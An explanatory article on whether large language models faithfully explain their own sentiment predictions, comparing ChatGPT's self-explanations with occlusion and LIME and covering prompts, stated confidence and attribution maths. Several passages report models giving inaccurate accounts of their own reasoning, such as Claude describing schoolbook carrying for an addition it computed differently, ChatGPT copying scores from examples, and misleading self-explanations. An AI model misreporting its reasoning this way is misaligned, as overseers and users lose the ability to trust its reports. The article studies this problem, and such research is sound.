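# Can large language models faithfully explain their own sentiment predictions? Self-explanations compared with occlusion and LIME

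## The question and the 2023 study that posed it

Sentiment classification is the task of deciding whether a text expresses a favourable or an unfavourable opinion. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, can do this on request, and they often explain their answer unprompted. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023) includes a typical example. A user gave ChatGPT one sentence from a review of a *Lord of the Rings* film and asked whether the review was positive or negative. ChatGPT replied that it appeared to be positive and cited three phrases as signs of admiration: "gorgeously elaborate", "expanded vision" and "Middle-earth".

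"Middle-earth" is an odd item in that list because it is the story's setting, which a hostile review would mention too. The name may have pushed the prediction towards positive, since films set there have many admirers. Or it may have had no effect, and ChatGPT listed it only because it came at the end of an admiring phrase. The reply doesn't show which is true. Nor does it show whether "gorgeously elaborate" affected the prediction, though that phrase seems a more plausible choice. Huang and colleagues set out to test whether the words ChatGPT names are the ones that affected its prediction.

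An explanation that a model writes for its own prediction is a *self-explanation*. The three phrases above are a loose example, a short list without scores. A *feature attribution* is stricter and gives each word of the input a score for its importance to the prediction. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes this as a list of numbers, *a* = (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ), where *n* is the number of words in the input and *a*ᵢ is the estimated importance of the *i*-th word. ChatGPT can also produce feature attributions. For the sentence "Offers that rare combination of entertainment and education", it gave 0.75 to "entertainment" and "education", 0.5 to "offers" and "rare", and zero to every other word.

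Before chatbots, attributions usually came from a *post-hoc method*, a procedure that a researcher runs from outside the model after a prediction to work out what influenced it. Some of these methods delete or replace words and record how the output changes. Others use calculus to measure how sensitive the output is to each word, or fit a simple model that imitates the complicated one near a single input. All of them work on classifiers that cannot generate text. A language model can generate a self-explanation along with its prediction, with little extra computation, but no step in that process checks the explanation against whatever produced the prediction. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, go further and argue that language models have no access to the internal processes behind their outputs. That is probably too strong, because Mayne, Kang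 and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found that self-explanations from 18 recent models help an observer predict the same models' answers to related questions, although 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations were highly misleading.

### Plausible and faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, criticized researchers for conflating plausibility with faithfulness, since an explanation can have either without the other. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, though many studies measure it by how closely the explanation matches one a person would give. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what determined the model's prediction.

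Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, trained a classifier on IMDb film reviews, where it reached 95.9 per cent accuracy. They then built a second model, an editor, that searches for a small, fluent change to a text that will reverse the classifier's label. One of the reviews was positive throughout. Its writer was impressed by the depth of the characters, thought the acting outstanding, called the film fun, and closed with the rating "7/10". When the editor changed only the 7 to a 4, the classifier's label went from positive to negative.

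Suppose that someone had explained the original verdict by naming "impressed", "outstanding" and "fun". Most readers would accept that at once. They would also expect the verdict to survive a change in the rating, since so much praise remained, and they would be wrong. The edit does not prove that the praise counted for nothing, only that it could not hold the verdict up against a low number. But an explanation that leaves the number out has missed what decided the case. Nor was the review a freak. Ross and colleagues looked at 902 reviews where the editor needed to change no more than about one word in twenty, and numerical ratings were among the items it changed most often relative to how common they were. (The classifier in this example writes no explanations of its own, so the three-word list is hypothetical.)

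The confusion matters most when somebody acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, even worse than an obviously poor one, because the judge has no reason to distrust it.

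### Why there is no answer key

Jacovi and Goldberg argue against asking people to grade explanations for faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanations. For the same reason, nobody can write a set of correct explanations to compare against. Annotators who highlight the words that make a review positive record why they themselves would call it positive, so a comparison with their highlights measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

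Checking whether an explanation helps its users does not solve this problem. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and ignore the silly ones, and their decisions would improve, even though none of the highlights would accurately describe what the model had done.

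A more serious proposal is to look inside the model, which researchers have done with some success. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how its model Claude adds 36 and 59. One internal path estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out its last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When a user asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook procedure of carrying the 1, which does not match the part of the computation that the researchers found. But the method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even on short prompts, and a person needs a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of only tens of words. It also requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders do not have for ChatGPT or Claude.

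Researchers who can train the model themselves can also test explanations by planting a token that they know determines the label. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added examples to a sentiment dataset in which an invented token fixed the label regardless of the rest of the text. The model they trained on the mixture scored close to 100 per cent on a test set where every example contained such a token, while a model trained only on the original data scored 50 per cent, which is chance. The first model must therefore rely on the planted token, and a good attribution method ought to rank it at the top. They wanted a known answer because standard methods can disagree. When they first applied four of them to the same classifier and an ordinary sentence, one gave the word "eastwood" the highest importance in the sentence, two the lowest, and one a middling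 score. The results alone could not show which was right. Planting establishes the right answer only for the planted token, and Huang and colleagues ruled it out for ChatGPT because of the cost and the restrictions on retraining a model that OpenAI keeps on its own servers.

The gap remained two years later. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an attempt to train models to explain themselves faithfully, which requires faithful explanations as training data. The researchers constructed "pseudo-faithful" explanations from the word that a post-hoc attribution method scored as most influential. They used that method's output in place of ground truth, so any errors it made carried over into the training data.

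Faithfulness then has to be inferred from the model's behaviour. If an explanation ranks certain words as the most important, deleting them should change the prediction, and deleting the lowest-ranked words should not. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this test, known as erasure, assumes that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently of the rest. They report this assumption without endorsing it, and ordinary language often breaks it, since the effect of "good", for example, depends on whether "not" comes before it.

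Herrewijnen and colleagues add a difficulty specific to large language models, which may still predict a sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word has been deleted. This may mean that the explanation was wrong and the deleted words never mattered. It may also mean that the words did matter in the full sentence, but the model fell back on general knowledge once they were missing. A deletion test alone cannot distinguish these two cases, so its result is evidence about faithfulness but does not measure it.

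Jacovi and Goldberg advise against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find an input for which it departs from what the model did. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task. They suggest a method that fails on question answering might still be faithful enough for the sentiment of film reviews.

### Why film reviews

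Huang and colleagues chose sentiment analysis because researchers often try out attribution methods on it first. People expect strong words such as "fantastic" and "terrible" to get high scores, so anyone can quickly see whether an attribution looks sensible.

Self-explanations are convenient, but they can mislead. A person who has never seen the classifier can list the emotional words in a review, and a language model can do the same without any information about what influenced the prediction. When a self-explanation picks out "fantastic", it may reflect the word's influence on the prediction or just what people generally say about reviews. Huang and colleagues came to suspect that ChatGPT was imitating the explanations humans give.

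People's sense of which words matter is not very reliable either. In *Thumbs up?* (2002), Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan asked two graduate students to list words that would separate good film reviews from bad ones. The students chose words such as "dazzling", "gripping", "awful" and "boring". Counting those words classified 58 per cent of reviews correctly with one student's list and 64 per cent with the other's, where guessing would give 50. A third list, which drew on word frequencies in the reviews, reached 69 per cent and included "still", the question mark and the exclamation mark. The comparison is not quite fair, because the third list was made after looking at the test data, but few people would have thought of "still", which appears in sentences conceding that a film was worth seeing after all. Some sentences, such as "How could anyone sit through this movie?", contain no obviously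 negative word to highlight.

Language models carry sentiment in places where a reader would not look, such as commas. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found a pattern of internal activity in small open models that tracks how positive or negative a text is. Erasing this pattern throughout removed 76 per cent of the accuracy above chance on film-review sentences, and erasing it only at the commas removed 36 per cent. The commas seem to hold a running summary of the words before them, so the sentiment does not originate there. A reader would dismiss a highlighted comma as a mistake, even though these models' predictions depend on that position.

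The sentences in that experiment came from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which Huang and colleagues also used. *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) introduced the dataset, which was built from 11,855 single sentences from Rotten Tomatoes reviews. Three people rated each sentence, and each phrase within it, on a slider from very negative to very positive. Single sentences are harder to classify than whole reviews, where a classifier can rely on a few strong words. They also suit deletion tests, since a short sentence has few words to remove.

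### The design of the study

Huang and colleagues drew 100 sentences at random from the treebank's test set and turned the ratings into two labels, positive and negative. The sample is small because the full set of experiments took around half an hour per sentence. They ran ChatGPT with deterministic decoding, which makes the model always output its most probable next token, so in principle the same prompt returns the same text every time. They used four prompts to ask for a prediction and an explanation, varying which came first and whether the explanation scored every word or only listed the most important ones.

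The study compares these self-explanations with two post-hoc methods. *Occlusion* scores a word by how much the prediction changes when that word alone is removed. *LIME* removes many random sets of words, collects the prediction for each resulting text, and fits a linear model to these predictions. The linear model's coefficients serve as the word scores. Both methods require only sending texts to the language model and reading its answers.

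The comparison leaves out gradient methods, despite their long use on earlier models, because the researchers could not compute gradients for ChatGPT. A language model represents each word internally as a list of numbers. The gradient measures how fast the output would change if those numbers changed slightly, and computing it requires working backwards through the model's weights. OpenAI kept the weights private and offered access through an API, an interface that accepted text and returned text. The API also did not provide the probabilities ChatGPT assigned to its output tokens, so the researchers had to use a confidence figure that the model wrote along with its label.

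The study then compared the explanations in two ways. Five measures of faithfulness use different forms of erasure to check whether removing words affects the prediction as the explanation implies it should. Other measures don't depend on the model's behaviour and assess agreement, meaning how far two explanations of the same prediction pick out the same words and rank them alike. The results apply to the ChatGPT of 2023, which is several generations behind current models.

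ChatGPT's self-explanations did about as well as occlusion and LIME on the faithfulness measures, and no method was clearly ahead. But the explanations differed greatly in which words they marked as important.

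## Asking the model for a prediction and an explanation

ChatGPT has no separate function for explaining a prediction, so Huang and colleagues had to get the label, the explanation and the confidence figure from one written reply. The wording of the request therefore determined what kind of explanation they received. They put their instructions in the system message, which precedes the conversation and sets the task, and sent each review as a user message.

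### Four prompts

Two of the prompts ask the model to write the explanation before the prediction (*explain-then-predict*, or E-P), and the other two ask for the prediction first (*predict-and-explain*, or P-E). Oana-Maria Camburu and colleagues compared the same two orders in 2018, using models they trained on pairs of labels and explanations. The order matters because a language model writes its reply one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. ChatGPT's explanation can therefore influence its prediction under E-P, but not under P-E.

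Each order has a full version and a top-k version. In the full version, ChatGPT gives every word and punctuation mark a score from −1 to 1, to three decimal places. A *top-k explanation* lists the k most important words without scores. In all four cases, ChatGPT also gives a label (1 for positive, 0 for negative) and a confidence between 0 and 1.

ChatGPT returns the full scores as Python tuples, bracketed pairs such as ('wonderful', 1.000). Huang and colleagues at first had great difficulty getting the scores in a consistent format, and ChatGPT followed this one best. They worried that answering in such an unnatural way might make the scores less faithful. This was one reason for the top-k prompts, which they worded as naturally as they could while keeping the replies easy for a program to read.

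They also told ChatGPT that it "does not matter whether or not the sentence makes sense" and that it should do its best. The later experiments delete words from the reviews and ask for a new prediction, and without this instruction ChatGPT sometimes refused to classify the remaining text. But the instruction also pushes the model to guess when the evidence is gone. Given a review reduced to a single comma, ChatGPT still returned 0.50.

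One of the sentences that went through both full prompts recommends Ford for an Oscar, on the strength of "this wonderful portrait of a conflicted soldier". The P-E reply opens with (1, 0.9), which means positive with a confidence of 0.9. These are some of the scores:

| Word | Score under E-P | Score under P-E |
|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| deserves | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| portrait | 0.5 | 0.7 |
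| Ford | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Oscar | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| soldier | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| conflicted | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| of | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The two replies agree about "wonderful" and not much else. "Conflicted" counts against the film in one and shares second place in the other.

For the top-k prompts, the example is a review that begins "A film that takes you inside the rhythms of its subject". ChatGPT replied "rhythms, experience, watch, 1, 0.9" to the E-P prompt and "1, 0.8, rhythms, experience, watch" to the P-E prompt, so the words are the same and only the confidence differs. But with the full P-E prompt, its top three words for this sentence were different. It scored "rhythms" at 0.7 and both "inside" and "experience" at 0.6, while "watch" got 0.4, behind "film" and "subject". It also left out the last "you", one of the sentence's 19 words and punctuation marks. Anyone who repeats the study should check that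 the list matches the sentence before attaching scores to words.

The published rule for choosing k contains a slip. Huang and colleagues print it as min(1, ⌊L/5⌋), where L is the number of words and the half-brackets mean rounding down. The smaller of 1 and another number can never exceed 1, yet their example lists three words. They must have meant max(1, ⌊L/5⌋), which gives one word for every five and at least one for very short sentences. For 19 tokens that makes 3. (It also makes 3 if L leaves out the punctuation, so the example doesn't show which way they counted.)

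### Sentiment or influence

A feature attribution should measure a word's importance to the prediction. The full prompts use the word "importance", but they define the scale by sentiment, from −1 for negative to 1 for positive. A word's sentiment can differ from its influence on a prediction, and the replies suggest that ChatGPT did not always interpret the request the same way.

One reviewer remarks that it is "never a good sign" when the star spends the whole film in a coma. Under E-P, ChatGPT scored "good" at 0.8, "sign" at 0.6, "coma" at −0.7 and "never" at −0.5, then labelled the review negative with a confidence of 0.7. The 0.8 is sensible as a rating of the word "good", but odd as a measure of its influence, since "good" is part of the complaint here. All the scores in the reply add up to +2.3, so ChatGPT cannot have reached its negative label by adding them. Nobody had told it to,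 but a reader who takes the scores as contributions to the label would expect a positive one.

The P-E wording comes closer to asking about influence, because it asks how important each word was "to your classification", but it keeps the same scale. ChatGPT's P-E replies for the Ford and "rhythms" sentences contain no negative scores. Neither does its reply for a review it labelled negative, which warns that even "die-hard fans of Japanese animation" will find the film a challenge. "Challenge" gets +0.4. The scores seem to represent how strongly each word supported the verdict, whether positive or negative, which would also explain the 0.8 for "conflicted", but three replies are too few to be sure.

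The difference affects deletion tests. If the scores express sentiment, removing the highest-scored words first from the coma review takes out "good" and leaves "coma". The tester would need to reverse the signs for negative reviews under E-P, but doing the same under P-E might put the least important words first. The top-k prompts have a milder form of this problem because the most significant words must be "ranked from the most positive sentiment to the least positive", a strange order for a negative review. Huang and colleagues ignore the order when they score these lists, but the wording may still have affected which words ChatGPT picked.

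### What explaining did to accuracy

When Huang and colleagues asked only for a label and a confidence, ChatGPT classified 92 of the 100 sentences correctly. It got 88 right under P-E and 85 under E-P. The top-k versions did worse, with 83 for P-E and 80 for E-P.

The three-point gap between the two orders is only three sentences and could easily be chance. Even if P-E corrected three of E-P's errors and added none of its own, all three differences would favor the same order by chance one time in four. The top-k versions show the same gap, but they were tested on the same 100 sentences, so they add little evidence. The drop from 92 to 80 is harder to attribute to chance.

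Accuracy also fell by four points when ChatGPT explained its prediction afterwards (P-E). ChatGPT had already written the label by then, so the text of the explanation cannot have caused the drop. If the drop is real, its cause must lie in the instructions. Besides asking for scores, the P-E prompt includes a line about sentences that make no sense, which the label-only prompt lacks. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite the effect as a reason to measure sensitivity to prompts separately, so that testers don't mistake it for evidence about an explanation.

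Under E-P, the explanation itself may be the problem. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, often helps with mathematics, so one might have expected explaining first to help here too. Huang and colleagues think sentiment analysis differs because scores for separate words cannot adequately represent the reasoning behind a judgement. That seems at least partly right. In arithmetic, the next step depends on the intermediate result, but a list that gives "never" −0.5 and "good" 0.8 doesn't show that the two words belong together.

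Yet later models, writing ordinary prose instead of scores, have shown similar losses. Vamvourellis and Mehta (2025), in *Reasoning or Overthinking*, gave three OpenAI models 4,845 sentences from financial news to label as positive, neutral or negative. They compared a bare label, a label followed by an explanation, and a short or long explanation followed by a label. On the sentences where all the human annotators agreed, the models obtained these macro F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that gives each of the three labels equal weight, with 1 as the maximum):

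| Model | Label only | Label, then explanation | Short explanation, then label | Long explanation, then label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.890 | 0.830 | 0.776 | 0.799 |
| GPT-4o | 0.895 | 0.865 | 0.841 | 0.866 |
| o3-mini | 0.797 | 0.825 | 0.776 | 0.784 |

GPT-4.1 shows the same order as ChatGPT did in 2023. Whether the label or a long explanation came first made hardly any difference for GPT-4o. The exception is o3-mini, a reasoning model that works through a problem in hidden text before it replies, so even its "label only" answers follow some reasoning.

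When GPT-4.1 gave a short explanation first, neutral sentences that it wrongly called positive made up 21.1 per cent of the whole dataset, up from 14.4 per cent. Perhaps a model that has to find reasons before predicting will find something favourable in a routine announcement. Some of the errors are debatable. Annotators tended to treat even a one per cent rise in sales as good news, while models that reasoned at length sometimes called such a rise neutral, which Vamvourellis and Mehta accept may be sound economics. The lower scores show less agreement with quick human judgements, which may not mean worse predictions. The same reservation applies to the film-review treebank, whose labels are also human ratings.

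Whole film reviews are easier to classify, and thinking first makes less difference. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Task Complexity Matters*, tested seven models with thinking mode on and off. On IMDb reviews, without worked examples in the prompt, thinking changed F1 by between −0.9 and +2.1 percentage points. Their prompt always requested a label followed by a brief explanation, so these figures show the effect of adding thinking to P-E. They noticed that models thinking about a plainly positive review often brought up a small fault, such as a weak subplot, and occasionally labelled the review negative as a result. Thinking helped in 12 of 14 comparisons when there were 27 emotions to choose from, by as much as 16 points. That result may not be general, as *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) reports that step-by-step reasoning did not help models predict the emotions in personal posts averaging 259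 words.

Asking for the explanation in a separate message, after the model has given its label, keeps the request from affecting the prediction. Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, asked three small open models for the label alone, then asked in the next message which phrase had most influenced it. This is still predict-and-explain, but the prediction is the same one the plain prompt would have produced.

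### Each prompt makes a different model

Huang and colleagues describe a language model as a function, **x**_q = g(**x**_c), where **x**_c is all the text in the context and **x**_q is the text that the model generates. The weights determine g, but the context contains the system message as well as the review, so changing the system message changes how reviews map to predictions even when the weights stay the same. Here f_EP(x) denotes the prediction on review x under the E-P prompt, and f_PE(x) denotes the prediction under P-E. Their different accuracies are one sign that these are two different classifiers.

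An explanation of f_EP is then not an explanation of f_PE. If the two replies about the Ford sentence differ on "conflicted", both may be right, because the word may have affected the two predictions differently. For the same reason, comparing the scores from the two orders doesn't show which order produces more faithful explanations. Each self-explanation needs to be compared with post-hoc methods run on the classifier it explains.

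To measure how "like" in "I really like this movie" affects the E-P classifier, a researcher sends ChatGPT both that sentence and "I really this movie", each with the complete E-P prompt. ChatGPT writes a full list of word scores each time, and the researcher discards the second list. A prompt that asked only for the label would cost much less to run, but it would measure a different classifier, because under E-P ChatGPT scores the words of the altered sentence first and then chooses a label with the new scores already in its context.

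The top-k lists break this rule, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. ChatGPT produces such a list only when asked, and asking creates a third and a fourth classifier. They ignored the difference and treated the list as an outside explainer's account of the E-P or P-E classifier, so strictly speaking the top-k results do not test self-explanations. They also report these results with accuracies of 80 and 83 per cent, which belong to the top-k prompts, while their text names the full prompts as the target. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to decide which classifier receives the shortened sentences.

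The prompt can change the probability a model gives to an answer even when the answer stays the same. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four sets of factual questions, holding each model's answer fixed and measuring its probability after different prompts. The average probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which also asked for a confidence. The ranking of answers by probability also changed. A correct answer had a higher probability than a wrong one 57 per cent of the time after the bare question and 76 per cent of the time after the original prompt, where guessing would give 50. The size of the effect may not carry over from factual questions to sentiment, but the result supports the decision to keep the whole prompt in place.

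### Rounded scores and copied scores

ChatGPT's word scores were coarse. The sentences averaged 18.2 words, but ChatGPT used only 2.72 distinct values per sentence under E-P and 5.69 under P-E. The prompts asked for three decimal places, but the E-P replies often gave 0.500.

This produces ties, such as the five words that score 0.5 and the eleven tokens that score zero in the E-P reply for the Ford sentence. A test that deletes words in order of importance needs a complete ranking, so Huang and colleagues broke ties at random. The test's results therefore depend partly on chance, more so under E-P than under P-E.

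They suggest that ChatGPT rounds its scores because training on human feedback made it answer as a person would. A person might say that a word matters "about half", but is unlikely to say 0.6423. They could not test this because they would have needed to compare ChatGPT with a version from before that training. They add that coarse scores may be easier for people to understand. Randl and colleagues are more critical, objecting that language models were never designed to produce a numerical importance for every token.

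Huang and colleagues tried to get finer scores by few-shot prompting, or putting worked examples in the prompt. They made up the scores in these examples from intuition, deliberately using values such as 0.859 and −0.635. The scores in the new replies looked less round, but in one reply ChatGPT gave every "the" exactly 0.033, the value "the" had in an example, and gave "great" exactly 0.825, a value that also came from an example. It also gave 0.033 to "game", "top", "absolute" and other tokens, so 15 of the 25 tokens had that score, and the reply contained only eight distinct values.

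Copying scores from an example is worse than rounding them, because a copied score of 0.825 for "great" reflects the researchers' judgment of the word in another sentence. It would look just as precise if "great" had played no part in the new prediction. Huang and colleagues call this behaviour "fundamentally flawed" and ran their main experiments without examples. The copying shows how readily ChatGPT filled in the requested format from whatever source was available, though it doesn't prove that the scores given without examples were also imitations.

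### Confidence in place of probability

Deletion tests also need a number for the prediction, because a small change may leave the label the same. This number is usually the probability the model assigns to the label token. For example, a model might give "1" a probability of 0.93 just before writing it, and "0" most of the rest. Huang and colleagues did not have access to these probabilities, so they used the *stated confidence*, the number the model writes to express its certainty.

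The prompts ask for ChatGPT's confidence in the label it has chosen, but the formulas treat that number as the prediction f(x) and count a review as positive when f(x) is above 0.5. For positive reviews, the two are the same. The reply about the coma ended with (0, 0.700), meaning 70 per cent certain of a negative label, and if 0.7 went straight into the formula, the review would count as positive. Subtracting the confidence from 1 whenever the label is 0 would fix this, giving 0.3 here, but the paper does not mention doing so.

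The researchers probably converted confidence in a negative label into a probability of positive sentiment by subtracting it from 1, or else took accuracy directly from the labels. Applying a cutoff of 0.5 to unconverted confidences would have turned nearly every confident negative into a positive, making accuracies of 85 or 92 per cent impossible unless the sample held very few negative reviews. The printed predictions do not show which method was used. A review that calls a film "hideous" has 0.00, which is consistent with conversion, but another that complains a story "flattens instead of sharpens" has 0.70, which is either an unconverted confidence or a mistake by ChatGPT. The choice can change a result completely. If deleting a word changes the output from (0, 0.8), a negative label with 0.8 confidence, to (1, 0.8), the converted prediction jumps from 0.2 to 0.8, while the unconverted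 prediction stays at 0.8 even though the label has reversed.

Even after conversion the figure is coarse, and this remains true of much newer models. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, ran the open model Qwen3-32B on 872 sentences from the same film-review treebank. It produced only eight different confidence values, and more than half of them were exactly 95 per cent. They saw similar bunching in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it persisted when they switched on reasoning in either model.

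When token probabilities are available, the hidden detail can be recovered from the digits of the stated number. Merdjanovska and colleagues take the average over all the digits that the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities:

c = Σ 10d · P(tens digit = d) + Σ d · P(units digit = d), with d running from 0 to 9.

In an invented example, a model writes "95" after giving the tens digit a probability of 0.8 for 9 and 0.2 for 8, and the units digit a probability of 1 for 5. Then c is 72 + 16 + 5 = 93. If deleting a word shifts the tens-digit probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, c falls to 91, though the model may well still write "95". The calculation is approximate because it treats the two digits as independent. It raised the number of distinct values from at most 12 to at least 630 on each of four datasets, but only slightly improved how well they distinguished right answers from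 wrong ones.

The eight values could still be useful if they rose and fell with the token probability, but recent evidence suggests that they do so only weakly. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probability in 30 open models on eight classification tasks, none of them sentiment analysis. The average correlation across individual examples was 0.135, where 1 would be perfect agreement. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.23, which means token probabilities account for about 5 per cent of the variation in stated confidence. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) reports little or no correlation for two models doing machine translation. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) also found that mean stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage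 points above mean token probability on the same items.

Correlations are low partly because the scores are bunched together. When a model gives 95 per cent for nearly everything, its scores vary too little to track another measure closely, and Zhang and colleagues found that the spread of the scores explained much of the pattern in their results. The two measures also tended somewhat to agree better on easier tasks, which would favour film reviews, but the trend across all eight tasks was not statistically reliable, so sentiment can't be assumed to be an exception without checking.

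Stated confidence does carry information about what a model will do. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and rate their confidence, then later decide whether to give the answer to a user or withhold it. Token probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, but stated confidence predicted the later decision better than it predicted correctness. Deletion tests are concerned with something else, how far a prediction moves when a word is removed, and neither token probability nor stated confidence can be assumed to be the right measure of that.

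Token probability would at least show smaller changes. But Kim and Kang found that its advantage over stated confidence depends on the text before the answer. On average, it ranked answers better than stated confidence did after the prompt that had produced them, slightly better after a prompt that asked only for a short answer, and worse after a bare question. A repeat of the 2023 study would therefore need to read the label's probability inside the full E-P or P-E reply. This is a problem under E-P, where the label follows a finished list of scores. If the list is full of high positive numbers, the model may be almost certain to write "1" next, however ambiguous the review is.

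## Computing occlusion and LIME on the same model

To score a word by occlusion, a researcher takes the confidence ChatGPT stated for the whole review and subtracts the confidence it states once that word is missing:

a(w) = f(x) − f(x₋w)

Here x is the review, x₋w is the review without the word w, and f is the prediction. If removing "wonderful" lowers f from 0.9 to 0.6, "wonderful" scores 0.3. A negative score means that removing the word raised the prediction.

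Huang and colleagues take the method from Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, who tried it on the same film-review treebank with networks they had trained themselves. Their score was a little different. They started from −log P, where P is the probability of the correct label, and measured its relative change when a word went. In one network "masterpiece" scored 104, which means that −log P grew on average to 105 times its size. For a sentence whose correct label had a probability of 0.99, that would bring the probability down to 0.35. (The formula as printed has the opposite sign from their tables.)

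Li and colleagues used the correct label because they also wanted to find words that misled their networks. One was "revelatory", in a review that called a film "flat, but with a revelatory performance". Erasing it made the correct, negative label more likely. The formula for ChatGPT omits the correct label, which is appropriate because an explanation must also account for the model's mistakes.

LIME removes several words at a time. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it as a way to approximate any classifier, in the neighbourhood of a single input, with a simple linear one. For text, the standard Python version works as follows, according to Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*:

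1. Count the distinct words in the review and call the number d. Pick a random number s from 1 to d, then pick s of the words at random and delete them.
2. Send what is left to the model and record its prediction.
3. Repeat, by default until there are 5,000 altered texts.
4. Give each text a weight according to how close it is to the original.
5. Fit the linear model b₀ + b₁z₁ + … + b_d z_d to the predictions, where zⱼ is 1 if word j is still in the text and 0 if it is not. Choose the coefficients that make the weighted squared errors as small as possible. The score of word j is bⱼ.

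The weight in step 4 depends only on the number of missing words:

π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / 2ν²)

The width ν is 0.25 by default. For a review of 18 distinct words, a copy with one word removed gets a weight of 0.99, a copy with nine removed gets 0.50, and a copy with seventeen removed gets 0.01.

Some of LIME's defaults affect a replication. LIME deletes every copy of a repeated word together, so it would give "film" one score in the review about the coma, where ChatGPT's self-explanation gives it two. Ribeiro and colleagues also capped the number of words in an explanation and chose those words before fitting the final coefficients. A comparison that ranks every word has to remove this cap. The regression also includes a small penalty that pulls the coefficients towards zero. Mardaoui and Garreau ignore this penalty because it has little effect with 5,000 texts.

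To save time, Huang and colleagues cut the number of texts to ten per token, or 183 for an average sentence. With so few texts, the penalty and the random choice of texts both have more effect on the coefficients. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, write that LIME programs do not, to their knowledge, hold back any texts to check the fit, so the coefficients may partly reflect chance patterns in the sample.

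Occlusion and LIME both require sending every altered review with the full prompt that produced the self-explanation. Under E-P, ChatGPT writes its word scores before its label, so deleting a word from the review can affect the label directly or by changing those scores. The occlusion and LIME scores combine both effects. Under P-E, the label comes first, so only the change in the review can affect it.

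### Two scores for "bad"

Suppose a review consists of two words, "Not bad", and a classifier gives it a 0.7 probability of being positive. Suppose also that it gives 0.1 to "bad" alone, 0.4 to "not" alone, and 0.5 to an empty text. (The example and its numbers are invented.)

Occlusion gives "not" an attribution of 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 and "bad" an attribution of 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. Both words, even "bad", supported the positive prediction, because removing either one lowered the classifier's positive score.

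A linear fit that weights all four texts equally compares averages. The mean prediction is 0.55 with "not" and 0.30 without it, so "not" gets 0.25. For "bad" the means are 0.40 and 0.45, so it gets −0.05, and its sign has changed. Each set of scores implies a prediction for each of the four texts:

| Words left | Classifier | Implied by occlusion | Implied by the linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, bad | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.525 |
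| bad | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.275 |
| not | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.575 |
| neither | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.325 |

Occlusion is exact when at most one word is missing, but it is off by 0.7 for the empty text. The linear fit is off by 0.175 on all four texts. No pair of word scores could fit all four well, because "not" raises the prediction by 0.6 when "bad" follows it and lowers it by 0.1 when it stands alone. The two methods would agree if each word had the same effect whether or not the other was present.

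Han and colleagues show that this problem is general. They treat occlusion, LIME and six other methods as linear approximations of the same classifier, each fitted to a different set of altered inputs. They prove that an explanation that fits one set closely will fit some other set badly. Its error on that other set is at least the lowest worst-case error any linear model could achieve, which is 0.175 in the example. They conclude that looking for the best explanation is futile without first saying which alterations it should cover.

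The 0.3 measures how much the prediction for this review would change if only "bad" were removed, while the −0.05 measures the average effect of "bad" across versions of the review with more or fewer words removed. Neither is the true importance of "bad". A self-explanation that disagrees with one number may agree with the other, and the prompts given to ChatGPT did not specify which to estimate.

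LIME's coefficients also depend on its closeness weights. With the default width, the empty text gets a weight of only 0.0003 because all its words have been removed, and the weighted fit to the four texts gives 0.60 and 0.30, the same as occlusion. In an 18-word review, a text that lacks only "not" and "bad" still has a weight of 0.97, so it counts almost in full. The sign of a word's coefficient can therefore depend on the length of the review or on the width. With a real classifier, Mardaoui and Garreau found that the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width.

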